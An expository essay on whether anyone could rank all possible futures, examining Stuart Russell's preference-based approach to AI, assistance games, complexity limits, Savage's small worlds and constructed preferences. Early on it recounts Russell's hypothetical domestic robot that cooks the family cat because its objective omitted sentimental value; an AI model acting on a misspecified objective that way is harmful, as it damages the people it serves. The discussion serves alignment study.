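# Can Anyone Rank All Possible Futures? Cognitive and Computational Limits

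## What a ranking of whole futures is, and how large it would be

A preference ordering specifies, for any two things, which one a person prefers or whether the person values both equally. Economists apply the idea to goods and gambles. Some AI researchers apply it to the whole course of events from now on, because they want to define completely what people want and then have machines that serve it. The best-known advocate is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, whose *If We Succeed* (2022) describes human objectives as "our preferences among lotteries over complete futures". A lottery here is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

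There are far too many complete futures for any person or computer to go through one by one. This raises doubt about whether anyone could have preferences over all of them, and it creates a practical problem for engineers who want a machine to learn those preferences and act on them. The two issues need separate treatment because a person might have a preference that nobody, including that person, can compute with.

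### Why Russell defines preferences so broadly

Russell objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which engineers write down a fixed objective and a machine optimises it. His main concern is that the objective will omit things people care about. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he imagines a domestic robot looking after hungry children with an empty refrigerator. The robot cooks the family cat because it has data on the cat's nutritional value but none on its sentimental value. A designer can add sentimental value to the objective, but only after thinking of it. Russell proposes using the person's own preferences as the objective, without writing them down. These preferences cover everything the person might care about, including other people's lives and the arbitrarily distant future, and the machine has to learn them from what people do.

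Another reason Russell defines preferences over whole lives is to separate what people want from what they are unsure about. A careers counsellor tells Alice, a school-leaver, that she could be a librarian or a coal miner, and she hesitates. She doesn't know how she would take to coal dust or book dust, how to make the best of either career, or whether the local mine has a future. Any answer she gives mixes these uncertainties with what she actually wants. A complete future removes them, because it already includes how the dust felt and what became of the mine. Russell pictures two such lives as films that a viewer could compare, and he treats everyday choices as indirect evidence of preferences over whole lives.

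The cost of this move is that the objects of preference are now things nobody has ever seen written out in full.

### The basic terms, in one kitchen

Suppose Maya decides on each of three evenings whether to cook or order a takeaway. The *state* each evening is what is in the fridge and how much of the food budget is left. Her *action* is to cook or to order. A *future*, or trajectory, is a complete sequence of states and actions from the start of the period to its end. If chance plays no part, her three choices determine the states that follow, so there are eight futures, from cook-cook-cook to order-order-order. The *horizon* is the number of steps a planner looks ahead, which here is three.

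An *ordering*, or ranking, specifies which of any two of the eight futures Maya prefers, or that she is indifferent between them. It has to be consistent, so if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. A *utility function* gives each future a number, with higher numbers for futures she prefers.

The size of those numbers matters once chance is involved. Say Maya likes cook-cook-order best, cook-order-cook second and order-order-order least. This ranking doesn't tell us whether she would take the middle future for certain or toss a coin between the best and the worst. If her utilities are 10, 6 and 0, the coin toss is worth 5 on average, so she does better with the sure thing. If they are 10, 4 and 0, she does better with the coin toss, although the ranking is the same. Because Russell's formula includes lotteries, it requires a measure of how much better one future is than another,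 as well as a ranking. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if someone's preferences among lotteries satisfy a few axioms, including the consistency condition, that person chooses as if maximising the average value of some utility function.

A *reward function* scores single steps, and the utility of a future is the sum of its step scores. If a cooked evening is worth 2 points to Maya and a takeaway 1, then cook-cook-order is worth 5, and two numbers replace a table of eight. A utility function that can be written as such a sum is *additively separable*. Many real preferences are not. If Maya enjoys a takeaway only as a change, the value of tonight's depends on last night's dinner, and no fixed pair of scores can represent her preferences. The usual fix is to include last night's dinner in the state, so that the score can depend on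 it. But the state grows with everything the score has to take into account, and for someone who cares about the pattern of a whole month, it has to contain the whole month so far.

According to Russell, the sum of rewards follows from an assumption called stationarity. Stationarity means that if two futures begin with the same event and a person prefers one of them, the person still prefers it after that event has happened. Russell calls the assumption widespread but says that rational agents need not satisfy it. It also excludes people whose preferences change over time, as most people's do.

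A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation, such as "cook if there are vegetables, otherwise order". When deliveries arrive late or vegetables spoil at random, a policy leads to a lottery over futures rather than a single future, which is why the definition includes lotteries.

### Counting futures and comparisons

Each further evening doubles the number of futures. Thirty evenings give 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion.

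An interviewer wants Maya's complete ordering of these futures but can only ask her to compare two at a time. The interviewer assumes only that her preferences are consistent and contain no ties. Each question has two possible answers, so *k* questions can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orderings. Eight futures have 8 × 7 × 6 × … × 1 = 40,320 possible orderings. Fifteen questions can distinguish only 32,768, so the interviewer needs at least sixteen. With 2³⁰ futures, the number of possible orderings is the factorial of 2³⁰, whose base-2 logarithm is about 3.07 × 10¹⁰. The interviewer therefore needs at least about 30.7 billion questions, which would take some 970 years at one question a second, day and night.

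Finding only Maya's favourite future takes less time than ranking them all. Russell explains that it still cannot be quick if the interviewer knows nothing about the list, because any item a method skipped might be the best one. The interviewer needs to ask one question fewer than there are futures, which would take 34 years.

That figure is for one yes-or-no decision a day over one month. After 266 such decisions, or just under nine months, the number of possible futures passes 10⁸⁰, a common rough estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. With 300 decisions, there are about twenty billion futures for every atom, so no complete list of them could exist in a brain or anywhere else.

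Russell's own figures are larger still, because he starts from muscles. A person has about six hundred of them, and by his estimate the brain can send out new commands about every tenth of a second. That makes six thousand commands a second and about twenty trillion motor choices in a lifetime. Russell (2012) had already reached the same total in *Life*, a set of lecture slides, using 640 muscles and a hundred-year life. The number of possible futures is exponential in the number of choices. If every command were a yes or no, the number of futures would have about six trillion digits.

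To illustrate such numbers, Russell borrows an imaginary computer from the physicist Seth Lloyd, who worked out how fast a laptop could run if only the laws of physics limited it. It would be about 10³³ times faster than the fastest supercomputer of 2019. If it spent a year listing every possible sequence of English words, it would get only as far as the eleven-word sequences, because each further word multiplies the list by the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 200,000 words, the same machine would need at least tens of thousands of years to finish the twelve-word sequences.

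The figure of twenty trillion is a theoretical maximum that counts commands to every muscle at every moment, asleep or awake, and most of those commands are not really separate decisions. In an example from the 2012 slides, once a speaker has decided to say "tongue", the movements that produce the "t" do not depend on anything else in the speaker's life. Russell describes people as working through nested goals, from writing an essay to writing its introduction, and choosing words and keystrokes only at the lowest level.

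The counts also assume that preferences have no structure. If Maya simply likes home cooking, anyone can compare two of her months by counting the cooked dinners, even if there are a billion possible futures. Similarly, Go has around 10¹⁷⁰ positions, but learning programs play it better than any human after visiting only a tiny fraction of them, whereas the older planning methods of operations research typically stopped at about a million states. The arithmetic does rule out listing all the futures in order, and any method that has to visit every one. Russell draws a similarly limited conclusion from his own figures. He infers that people will often act against their preferences, but not that they have none.

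### Four tasks

"Having a ranking of all futures" can refer to four things, and evidence about one of them is often poor evidence about another.

*Holding* an ordering means that something about the person, perhaps a rule or a set of dispositions, fixes an answer for every pair of futures, even if no one ever asks. *Comparing* means taking two fully described futures and producing the answer. *Inferring* means trying, as an outside observer, to recover the ordering from the person's choices. *Finding* means identifying the best future the person can bring about or, when chance plays a part, the best policy.

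Chess shows how having a ranking differs from acting on it and from inferring it. Any competent player who wants to win has a complete ranking of finished games, with wins above draws and draws above losses, and can compare any two by looking at the results. But no human manages to find perfect play. Russell uses chess to argue that people miss the right move because the decision is too complex, not because anything is wrong with their preferences. If a player makes a move that leads to a forced loss, an observer who assumes perfect play will conclude that the player wanted to lose. Russell gives this as the reason why a machine that learns preferences from behaviour needs some model of how people think.

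A proof that finding the best future is hard does not show that holding a ranking or comparing two futures is hard. Even when a person can easily compare two futures, an observer may still be unable to work out that person's ranking.

In daily life people rarely get finished futures to compare, so what looks like trouble comparing futures can be trouble finding them. Russell admits that he can be unsure which of two Go positions he prefers, since he cannot work out what follows from each. A position is an unfinished game, and judging it requires estimating the best play from there on, which is a finding problem. Alice's trouble with the library and the mine is partly a finding problem too.

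### The standard models of decision

Most formal results about finding and inferring use one of three models.

The *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is the simplest. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a table of probabilities for the next state given the present state and action, and a reward function. Planners usually add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards. The value of a policy is the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the second, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. In an MDP the decision maker always sees the full state, as a chess player does.

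A *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, drops that last assumption. A driver cannot see what is behind a lorry or know what another driver intends, and a kitchen robot may be unable to tell whether the vegetables in a closed drawer have gone off. The planner has to work with a *belief*, which gives a probability for every possible state, and update it as observations come in. This makes planning harder. In an MDP with a hundred states, the planner needs an action for each state, while in the matching POMDP it needs one for every belief that might arise, and each belief is a list of a hundred probabilities.

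The *assistance game* adds a second player. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced it as CIRL in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A human H and a robot R act in the same world and share one reward function, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). The reward at each step depends on the state s, both players' actions, and a preference parameter θ from a set Θ of possibilities. Before play begins, a starting state and a value of θ are drawn from a probability distribution that both players know, but only the human observes θ. At every step both players see the state and choose their actions, and each then sees what the other did. Both players' policies can depend on everything that has happened so far, but only the human's can also depend on θ. In Maya's kitchen, θ might be the number of points a cooked dinner is worth to her, and the robot has to help with dinner while it is still working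 out that number from what she does.

Two features of this definition matter for how large the ranking would be. First, the human observes θ exactly and θ never changes, so the basic model assumes that the human has an ordering and full access to it. Second, utility is a sum of step rewards, which can express only some of the possible preferences over complete futures. Russell mentions extensions of the 2016 definition to people who are imperfectly rational or do not know their own preferences.

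### What "hard" means

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how the time or memory needed to solve it grows with the length of its description. Five classes matter here:

- **P** contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the description's length, such as its square or cube.
- **NP** contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The standard illustration, which Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, also use, is Sudoku: solving a puzzle can be painstaking, and checking a finished one takes seconds.
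- **PSPACE** contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Deciding who wins from a given position in the board game Hex, on boards of any size, is one of the hardest of these.
- **EXP** contains the problems solvable in exponential time. Chess on boards of any size is one of the hardest.
- **NEXP** stands to EXP as NP stands to P: a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and the solution itself may be exponentially long. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of planning for a team whose members each see different things.

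Each class contains the ones before it. A problem is *hard* for a class if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for everything in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Mathematicians have proved that P and EXP differ, so a problem that is hard for EXP has no polynomial-time algorithm. For problems that are hard for NP or PSPACE, the same conclusion depends on conjecture. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but Basu and Sabin reported that the question was still open in late November 2026. "Intractable" therefore means not solvable in polynomial time, assuming standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP.

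Those conjectures are less settled than they looked a year earlier. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* that an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. According to that hypothesis, 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about satisfying many small logical conditions at once, takes time exponential in the number n of its yes-or-no variables. The new algorithm runs in roughly exp(n/√log n). For a million variables that divides the exponent by about four, constants aside, but the running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so the result does not overturn intractability as defined here. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about formulas built from addition and multiplication that Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a central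 algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. This mildly supports P ≠ NP but does not prove it.

Hardness results concern the worst case, so they don't show that every instance of a problem is hard. Russell's example is colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbouring regions match. For a million regions, he stresses that only some maps may need something like 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, or about 10²⁷⁵ years on a 2019 supercomputer. The kind of logical reasoning engineers use to check chip designs also takes exponential time in the worst case, as far as anyone knows, but programs routinely solve such problems with millions of symbols.

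They also concern growth, and a single problem of fixed size does not grow. A computer that scores a billion of Maya's futures a second would get through her thirty evenings in about one second. Sixty evenings would take it 37 years, and ninety would take 39 billion years, nearly three times the age of the universe. The problem's description hardly changes, since only the number of evenings is different, which is why a method can take time proportional to the number of futures and still count as exponential. But if Maya's utility is the plain sum, with 2 points for cooking and 1 for a takeaway, and nothing stops her from cooking, the best plan for ninety evenings is to cook every night, and finding it requires no search.

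## Arguments about whether a person could hold such a ranking

Ninety evenings of dinners are easy to rank because Maya's ranking comes down to two numbers. Sceptics doubt that anything similar is true of a whole life. Put together from several authors, their case runs like this:

1. Someone who has a ranking of complete futures has, somewhere in the head, an answer for every pair of them.
2. A brain is finite. Russell puts it at about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and fifty yes-or-no decisions already produce more futures than that. No brain can store the answers one by one.
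3. Nobody has thought about more than a tiny fraction of the futures, so past reflection cannot have supplied the answers either.
4. When somebody does ask about two futures, the person builds an answer on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, and a different way of asking brings different considerations to mind.
5. So there was no answer before the question, and a machine that tries to learn the ranking is looking for something that does not exist.

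The claims about storage and past reflection are hard to dispute. The disagreement is over whether having an ordering requires stored answers, and whether something could settle an answer before a person is asked and works it out.

### Good-enough choices and small worlds

The economic theory of Herbert Simon's day assumed that a chooser had a pay-off for every possible outcome and enough computing power to find the best one. Simon thought no real organism fit this description. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes a chooser who sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and searches until a satisfactory one turns up. Someone hunting for a flat this way takes the first one that is dry and affordable.

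The flat-hunter may have a very fine-grained ranking of flats, not just one with two levels, because people also stop searching when the likely gain isn't worth the effort. The economist Peter Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, takes satisficing, Simon's term for this behaviour, to be a compromise of that sort. Simon's model is therefore a good argument about how people find options but a weak one about how they would compare two flats side by side.

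The statistician Leonard Savage had encountered the same limits a year before Simon's paper. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) argued that a person whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising average utility, calculated with the person's own probabilities. He called whatever the person is uncertain about a *world*, and a description of it that leaves out nothing relevant a *state*. His examples of worlds range from a single egg, which may be rotten, to the entire past, present and future of the universe.

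Savage also treats a chain of decisions as a single decision. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth. For Savage, a full option includes what the cook will do afterwards, as in "break it into the bowl, and if that spoils the omelette, have toast." If the option has to cover every later decision too, the cook is choosing a policy for life.

Savage summed up his approach in the proverb "look before you leap" and the rival approach in "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to the extreme, his approach would require a person to survey every possible policy for the rest of their life, in the smallest detail, and choose one now. He called this "utterly ridiculous" and added that nobody can plan even a picnic or play a game of chess that way. He proposed using the theory inside *small worlds*, problems that a person has simplified enough to consider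 everything before deciding. He had no general rule for choosing small worlds and thought the choice depended on judgement and experience.

Later writers have given this passage a lot of weight. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Are rational actor models “rational” outside small worlds?*, contrast a manufacturer who uses geometry to prove which soup tin needs the least metal with one designing a flight control system, where conditions are too complex and uncertain for such a proof. They think words like "optimal" can be harmful in the second kind of problem. Savage's son Sam Savage (2020), in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy*, agrees that nobody can model a large world the way one models a small one, but replies that people can still learn truths about the forces on an airliner from a paper aeroplane.

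Savage, though, is ridiculing the *task* of choosing a policy for life, which is a problem of finding one. His definition of preference, on the next page, requires no survey of the alternatives. Loosely, a person prefers one act to another if they would choose it when made to decide between only those two. He wants decisions to settle what a person prefers, at least in principle, and objects to asking people to introspect about it. A person can be disposed to choose one act over another even if the choice never comes up. Savage therefore offers a good argument against planning a life in advance, but he also gives the sceptics' opponents the definition they need to argue that a person could hold such a ranking.

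His account of how small worlds relate to large ones creates a separate difficulty. A small world ignores some of the distinctions between states of the large one. If the large world is a dozen eggs, each good or rotten, then "the brown egg is rotten" covers 2¹¹, or 2,048, states of the dozen. Similarly, "Alice becomes a librarian" covers an astronomical number of complete futures. If she prefers the library to the mine, she prefers one set of futures to another, and it doesn't follow that she prefers any particular future in the first set to any particular future in the second. Real choices are always between such sets, and nobody has ever seen a person choose between two complete futures.

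Savage also suspected that "the history of the universe" is irreparably vague, because a precise version would no longer cover everything. Formal models of AI avoid this problem by fixing the set of states in advance, which amounts to choosing a small world.

### Consistency and probabilities for everything

The economist Ken Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reads "utterly ridiculous" more broadly. Savage's axioms require only that a person's decisions be consistent. Binmore argues that this consistency comes from a process of adjustment that the axioms leave out. A decision maker starts with gut feelings, works out what she would think after different possible events, notices that the results conflict, and revises them until they are consistent. Savage did this himself in Paris, when his answers to a puzzle set by the economist Maurice Allais turned out to be inconsistent.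 According to Binmore, Savage thought this process absurd outside a small world because a person can examine every possibility in advance only in a small world.

Savage's sentence is about settling on a policy for life, so this is an interpretation, but it makes for a better objection. If people become consistent by working through cases, they are consistent only about the cases they have worked through, and nobody has worked through all possible futures. Dispositions to choose can be inconsistent, and then they don't form an ordering. Russell imagines a customer who would choose plain pizza over pineapple, sausage over plain, and pineapple over sausage. The customer really has these dispositions, but they don't rank the pizzas. Russell accepts that a robot can satisfy only the consistent part of such preferences, for instance by serving some pizza instead of none, and he claims only that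 adults' preferences over future lives are "roughly consistent". His argument doesn't settle whether they are, which is an empirical question.

The two writers also draw the boundary of a small world differently. Binmore counts any game as one almost by definition, while Savage thinks the look-first principle can't be applied even to a drastically simplified version of chess. A chess player knows every kind of thing that can happen but can't compute what follows from it, so more computing power would help. It wouldn't have helped a farmer in 1750 rank the possible futures of the next three centuries, because the farmer would have had no idea that some of them contained antibiotics.

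Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004), in *Rationality of Belief*, base an argument about probability on this kind of ignorance. Economic theorists often start from what Gilboa and his colleagues call the Grand State Space, in which each state settles every uncertainty, including how people come by their information. These theorists then expect a rational person to have a *prior*, meaning a probability for every state before any evidence comes in. But the person has nothing to base the prior on, because any evidence that might help in choosing the probabilities is already part of the description of the states. The prior therefore has to express what the person believed before having that evidence. The three authors do not object to probabilities over a limited set of states, especially if the person has met similar problems before.

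This threatens Russell's definition less than it seems to. Gilboa and colleagues do not dispute utility maximisation, and they treat tastes differently from beliefs. They point out that someone who buys a painting can be wrong about the chance that thieves will take it, but not about which painting pleases her more. A ranking of finished futures is a matter of taste in this sense. Even preferences among lotteries don't require a prior, because each lottery's probabilities are given. Alice needs a prior to work out which lottery a career in mining amounts to. Without one, it is hard for her to find the best life, but this doesn't settle whether she could rank lives that somebody had described to her.

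### Answers built on request

The strongest challenge to the idea that a person could hold such a ranking comes from *The Construction of Preference* (2006), edited by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. It argues that people often have no existing preference to report and construct one when asked. The best-known evidence is the preference reversal. Experimenters offer one bet with a good chance of a small prize and another with a small chance of a big prize. Many people choose the first bet but set a higher selling price on the second. One stored ranking could not have produced both answers. On this argument, the way a question is asked helps form the preference, and people had no ranking of the two bets until they were asked.

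The statistician Glenn Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, applied the same idea to Savage's theory. He argued that people construct their preferences and probabilities, as well as the small worlds in which they make those judgements. On this view, an expected-utility analysis is just an argument by analogy. It compares the decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance, and the comparison may or may not be convincing.

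However, the fact that people construct their answers when asked does little to show that they have no existing ranking. A pocket calculator computes the sum of 4,817 and 2,596 only when someone presses the keys, but the answer was always going to be 7,413. Opposite answers to two ways of asking the same question do count against an existing ranking.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) apply both complaints, about storage and about construction, to AI. They consider representing a person's preferences directly, as a list of comparisons between whole trajectories of the universe. This would avoid forcing the preferences into a reward function, but it would take up an extreme amount of space and give little or no guidance in new situations. In the example of Maya's kitchen, an entry might record that one fully described month is better than another,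 but once a bus runs late or a neighbour drops in, the month she is living matches no entry. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that any useful representation has to be compact, and they see compactness as part of what makes reward and utility functions so useful in practice.

That tells against lists, and Russell doesn't need a list. Their view of where preferences come from is a bigger problem for him. They regard "preference" as a thin notion, a bare "better than", which people arrive at from reasons. They propose modelling a decision in three stages. Separate procedures first judge the options by concepts such as beauty or helpfulness. Another procedure weighs those judgements against each other where it can, in a way that depends on the context, and then the person decides. (Where values resist weighing altogether, the person may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent.)

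Because these stages depend on context, a person can rank the same two futures one way on Monday and the other way on Tuesday, which supports the sceptic. If the stages always ran the same way, they would work like the calculator and give a fixed answer for any two futures.

### What a finite rule can settle

A finite brain can answer an enormous number of questions if it contains a rule for answering them. A child who knows the hundred sums of two single digits, and how to carry, can add any two ten-digit numbers. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ such pairs, and the child has seen almost none of them. The argument from storage therefore fails if people's preferences over futures come from a similar rule.

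The philosopher Saul Kripke set out the standard difficulty in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). All the sums that a person has ever done are compatible with some other rule that agrees with addition so far but differs for numbers the person has never encountered. Pointing to what the person is disposed to answer doesn't help much, because people are disposed to make mistakes, and they would die before finishing a long enough sum. Addition at least has a correct answer to check against, whereas the only authority on preferences is the person whose dispositions are in question. If Alice picks the mine when she is tired and the library when she is rested, the tired choice may be a slip, or it may reveal something she wants.

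A short rule can also take too much computation to apply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention a preference for road networks on which a travelling salesman can visit every town for less than a certain cost. Checking whether a network qualifies requires solving the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard. Twenty towns already allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips, though good programs avoid trying them all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a person could hold this preference. They also count the difficulty of computing a utility function as a reason to doubt that it describes what people really want.

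In this case, a person can have a rule without being disposed to give the answer it determines. Someone with the road preference might study two maps for a week and still be unable to say which is better, even though the rule ranks them. Russell thinks it is probably meaningless to attribute a preference to someone if it would affect no choice, actual or hypothetical. Whether the road preference would affect a hypothetical choice depends on how much time and paper we suppose the person has.

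### The two films

Russell's main reply to the sceptics is itself a hypothetical choice. He asks the reader to imagine watching two films, each showing a possible future life in enough detail and breadth to be a virtual experience of it. He claims the viewer could then say which life was better, or that they were equally good. He thinks a clear preference would often emerge long before the films filled in every detail. A plot summary might not be enough to decide, but he holds that the question has an answer "based on who you are now".

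He grants that nobody can carry out this test. That is no objection to it, since sugar in a sealed jar is soluble even if it never touches water. The difficulty is how the films would affect the viewer.

Russell himself writes that every experience modifies a person's preferences, and a virtual lifetime is a very large experience. Suppose Alice, the school-leaver, comes out of the mining film wanting to be a miner. She may have discovered something about what she wanted all along, which Russell calls preference update. Or forty virtual years underground may have made her care about what miners care about, which he calls preference change. Only an update would tell us what Alice wanted before the film, and an observer couldn't tell which of the two had happened.

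The philosopher C. B. Martin described the general problem in *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994). He imagined a dead wire connected to a device that makes it live the moment anything touches it. Current would flow if you touched the wire, even though the wire is dead now. Similarly, it could be true that Alice would choose the mine after watching the films, even though she doesn't prefer it now.

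A detached spectator would change less, but she would miss what coal dust is like for someone who has lived with it for years, and the films were meant to supply that kind of knowledge. We can't hand the decision to the person who has lived the life either, because Alice the miner and Alice the librarian may disagree. Bricker (2014), in *Prudence*, meets the same problem in defining prudence about one's life as a whole. A person's ideas of the good at different times may conflict radically, so knowing what someone prefers on a given day doesn't yet provide a standard for the whole life. Russell notes that this is a real dilemma in medicine, where people's wishes about treatment and end-of-life care often change dramatically once they are seriously ill.

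The order of viewing matters for the same reason. If the mining film changes Alice, she watches the library film as a former miner. David Sobel raised a similar problem in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). Someone who samples several lives in turn cannot come to the later ones as a newcomer, and he doubted that wiping the person's memory in between would help. Two fresh copies of Alice could each watch one film and mark it out of a hundred, but this would replace a choice with two separate valuations. In a preference reversal, a person chooses one option but gives the other a higher value.

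Length is another problem, because a film that left nothing out would last as long as the life it shows. Russell allows the experience to be compressed, but compressing fifty years into ten hours leaves about two seconds for each day. A vast number of different days would fit the same two seconds, so the viewer is again comparing bundles of futures.

How much the viewer has to remember depends on what she cares about. Someone who values a life by the total of its good moments can keep a running sum, and someone who values it by its best moment needs to remember one number. Russell compares five moments worth 10 each with one moment worth 40 and four worth nothing, and notes that preferring the second sequence violates no mathematical law. A viewer who cares whether people keep their promises has to remember more, because she needs to recall a promise from the first hour when she reaches the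 ninth. Experiments suggest that people judge long episodes mainly by their most intense moment and their end, so her verdict may leave out things that matter to her.

The claim that a preference would emerge early is weaker than it sounds, because a viewer who feels sure after ten minutes is partly forecasting the rest. Suppose Maya judges a thirty-evening film by the number of dinners she cooks in it. Even if one film shows only cooking and the other only takeaways, she can't be certain which she prefers until she has seen sixteen evenings, since after fifteen the second film could still tie. A forecast may be good enough when one life starts in a dungeon, but much less so when both start in a pleasant suburb.

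### Durian and Go

Sceptics can also point out that people often cannot say which of two careers they would prefer, which suggests that they don't prefer either. Russell answers that people can be unsure of a preference they have, and he distinguishes two ways this happens.

His example of *epistemic* uncertainty is durian, a fruit that some people rank above all others and some compare to sewage. He says he has avoided trying it so that he can stay neutral. He can't work out which group he belongs to just by thinking, but there is a fact about it, and he could learn more by tasting the fruit or by comparing his DNA with that of people who love or hate it. A robot with the right genetic data might know before he did. His example of *computational* uncertainty is the two Go positions that he can't choose between, because he can see the whole board and lacks only the calculation.

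This is a good answer to the argument from hesitation, but it doesn't show that there is a preference behind every hesitation. Durian is a favourable case because a bite takes seconds and barely changes the taster, and the reaction presumably depends largely on existing biology. Russell suggests that careers and life partners may be similar, but they are less like durian the longer they take to try. Even with durian, it is hard to say that tasting reveals an existing preference if someone would hate the first one and love the tenth.

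Go is a favourable case for a different reason. The player wants to win and the rules determine who has won, so there is a definite answer about which position is better if both sides play perfectly. But Russell might lose from a position that a perfect player would win, and then he has reason to want the other position. The same problem affects careers. Russell explains in a note that choosing between librarian and miner means comparing two probability distributions over complete futures, assuming that the person acts optimally from then on, which nobody does. This doesn't affect a ranking of finished lives, since there is nothing left to decide in them, but Alice's preference between the two jobs depends on how well she will in fact handle each.

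In practice, chess players estimate the value of a position when they stop calculating. Hammond builds a theory of choice on this. His agent draws a tree of possible decisions and events, cuts it off where the analysis gets too deep, and assigns a number to each cut end, as chess programs do. The agent then takes the best first step, sees what happens, expands the remaining tree and chooses again. In one of his examples, an agency is considering whether to deepen a village well. A first cost-benefit analysis may show that the extra pumping could lower the water table under neighbouring villages. A groundwater survey then becomes an option, though nobody had included it in the tree.

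Hammond thinks that decision trees can grow in ways that no one could have described beforehand, even in principle. This is a problem for anyone who wants an ordering to cover a fixed set of all futures. He says the number assigned where a tree is cut off should estimate the value that the decision will turn out to have had, which assumes that there will be some way of valuing what happened. His agent never needs the full ranking to act, but still has to be able to judge a future once it has arrived.

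### When ways of deliberating disagree

The preference reversals remain the hardest evidence to answer. Even if people are disposed to give an answer about any two futures, they might give one answer after watching films and another after listing reasons. We would then need a way to decide which disposition is the preference.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to decisions people make after longer deliberation, and they connect preferences with how people would act if they were more thoughtful, reflective and informed. This is a sensible approach when Alice is tired. It helps less if she spends one month reading about mining towns and the next reading about libraries, because she might have formed different preferences by reading in the opposite order.

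Russell asks a similar question about which ways of changing one's preferences are acceptable. He favours processes that a person doesn't expect to push their preferences in any particular direction, such as travelling widely or taking time alone to think, though he admits that some people would strongly dispute that these are neutral. Restrictions like this rule out changes caused by a blow to the head, but they still allow many ways of deliberating, which might lead to different preferences.

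Another option is to keep only the comparisons that hold under every reasonable way of deliberating. Suppose Maya ranks her futures by the number of home-cooked dinners when she thinks about her health, and by how often she switches between cooking and ordering when she thinks about boredom. Her eight three-evening futures form 28 pairs, and the two rankings contradict each other on eight of them. Six of those eight involve cooking every night, which is best for her health and tied for worst for boredom. The remaining comparisons are consistent because two consistent rankings share them, but they don't cover every pair.

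An ordering with gaps would be enough for some purposes. Russell says his claim about the films is perhaps stronger than he needs if the goal is only to prevent catastrophe. For that, adults only have to recognise a catastrophic future when someone describes it in detail. Nobody would have to watch a whole film of human extinction to recognise it as catastrophic, and it is hard to think of a reasonable way of deliberating that would favour it. Alice's choice between the library and the mine is much more likely to fall into one of the gaps.

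## Proofs about storing a ranking and choosing by it

This section sets the gaps aside and assumes that some rule in Alice's head ranks every pair of futures. Mathematicians have proved answers to several questions about how long such a rule must be and how much computation it takes to use. A ranking that needs little storage can require a very large amount of computation to choose by.

### How much memory a ranking takes

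If each of Maya's thirty evenings adds to her utility independently of the others, thirty numbers determine her whole ranking, each giving the extra value of a cooked dinner over a takeaway on one evening. If the value of cooking on one evening also depends on what she does on each of the others, she needs another number for each of the 435 pairs of evenings, or 465 numbers in all. Interactions among three evenings would add 4,060 more. Including interactions among larger groups, up to all thirty evenings, would bring the total to 2³⁰ − 1, one fewer than the number of futures. With that many numbers, she could represent any utility function.

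Storing an arbitrary ordering of the thirty-evening futures takes about 3.07 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under four gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The number of bits equals the interviewer's minimum number of questions because each yes-or-no answer supplies one bit. For fifty evenings, the ordering takes 5.5 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about 55 for each of the brain's 10¹⁵ synapses, and each further evening more than doubles the total. The additive version needs only one number per evening, so it grows from thirty numbers to fifty.

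Whatever code is used, almost all orderings have no short description, because there are far fewer short descriptions than orderings. A description is a string of zeros and ones, fewer than 2ᵏ strings are shorter than *k* bits, and each string can describe at most one ordering. So fewer than one in 10³⁰ of the orderings of Maya's thirty-evening futures has a description even a hundred bits shorter than 3.07 × 10¹⁰ bits. The exceptions have a *compact representation*, which is a formula, program or set of rules, much shorter than the ordering itself, from which someone could compute any comparison.

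The counting argument limits what a person who fits Russell's definition could be like. Past about fifty decisions, she can't judge every future on its own merits, so her ranking has to ignore most of what is in a future or combine it in some regular way. The argument is not evidence against the definition, because nobody supposes that people get their preferences by drawing at random from all possible orderings.

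### Comparing two futures and finding the best one

A salesman has to visit twenty towns and return home by a short route. He can compare any two tours by adding up the twenty distances in each, which takes a minute by hand. A table of the 190 distances between towns is therefore enough to rank all 6 × 10¹⁶ tours, but finding the shortest one is NP-hard.

As with chess, the ranking is easy to consult, but the best option is infeasible to find. Most proofs that choosing is hard are about cases like this.

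### Short rules that are slow to apply

Some compact rankings are hard to apply. For example, applying the earlier preference for road networks with a cheap enough round trip can require solving the traveling salesman problem.

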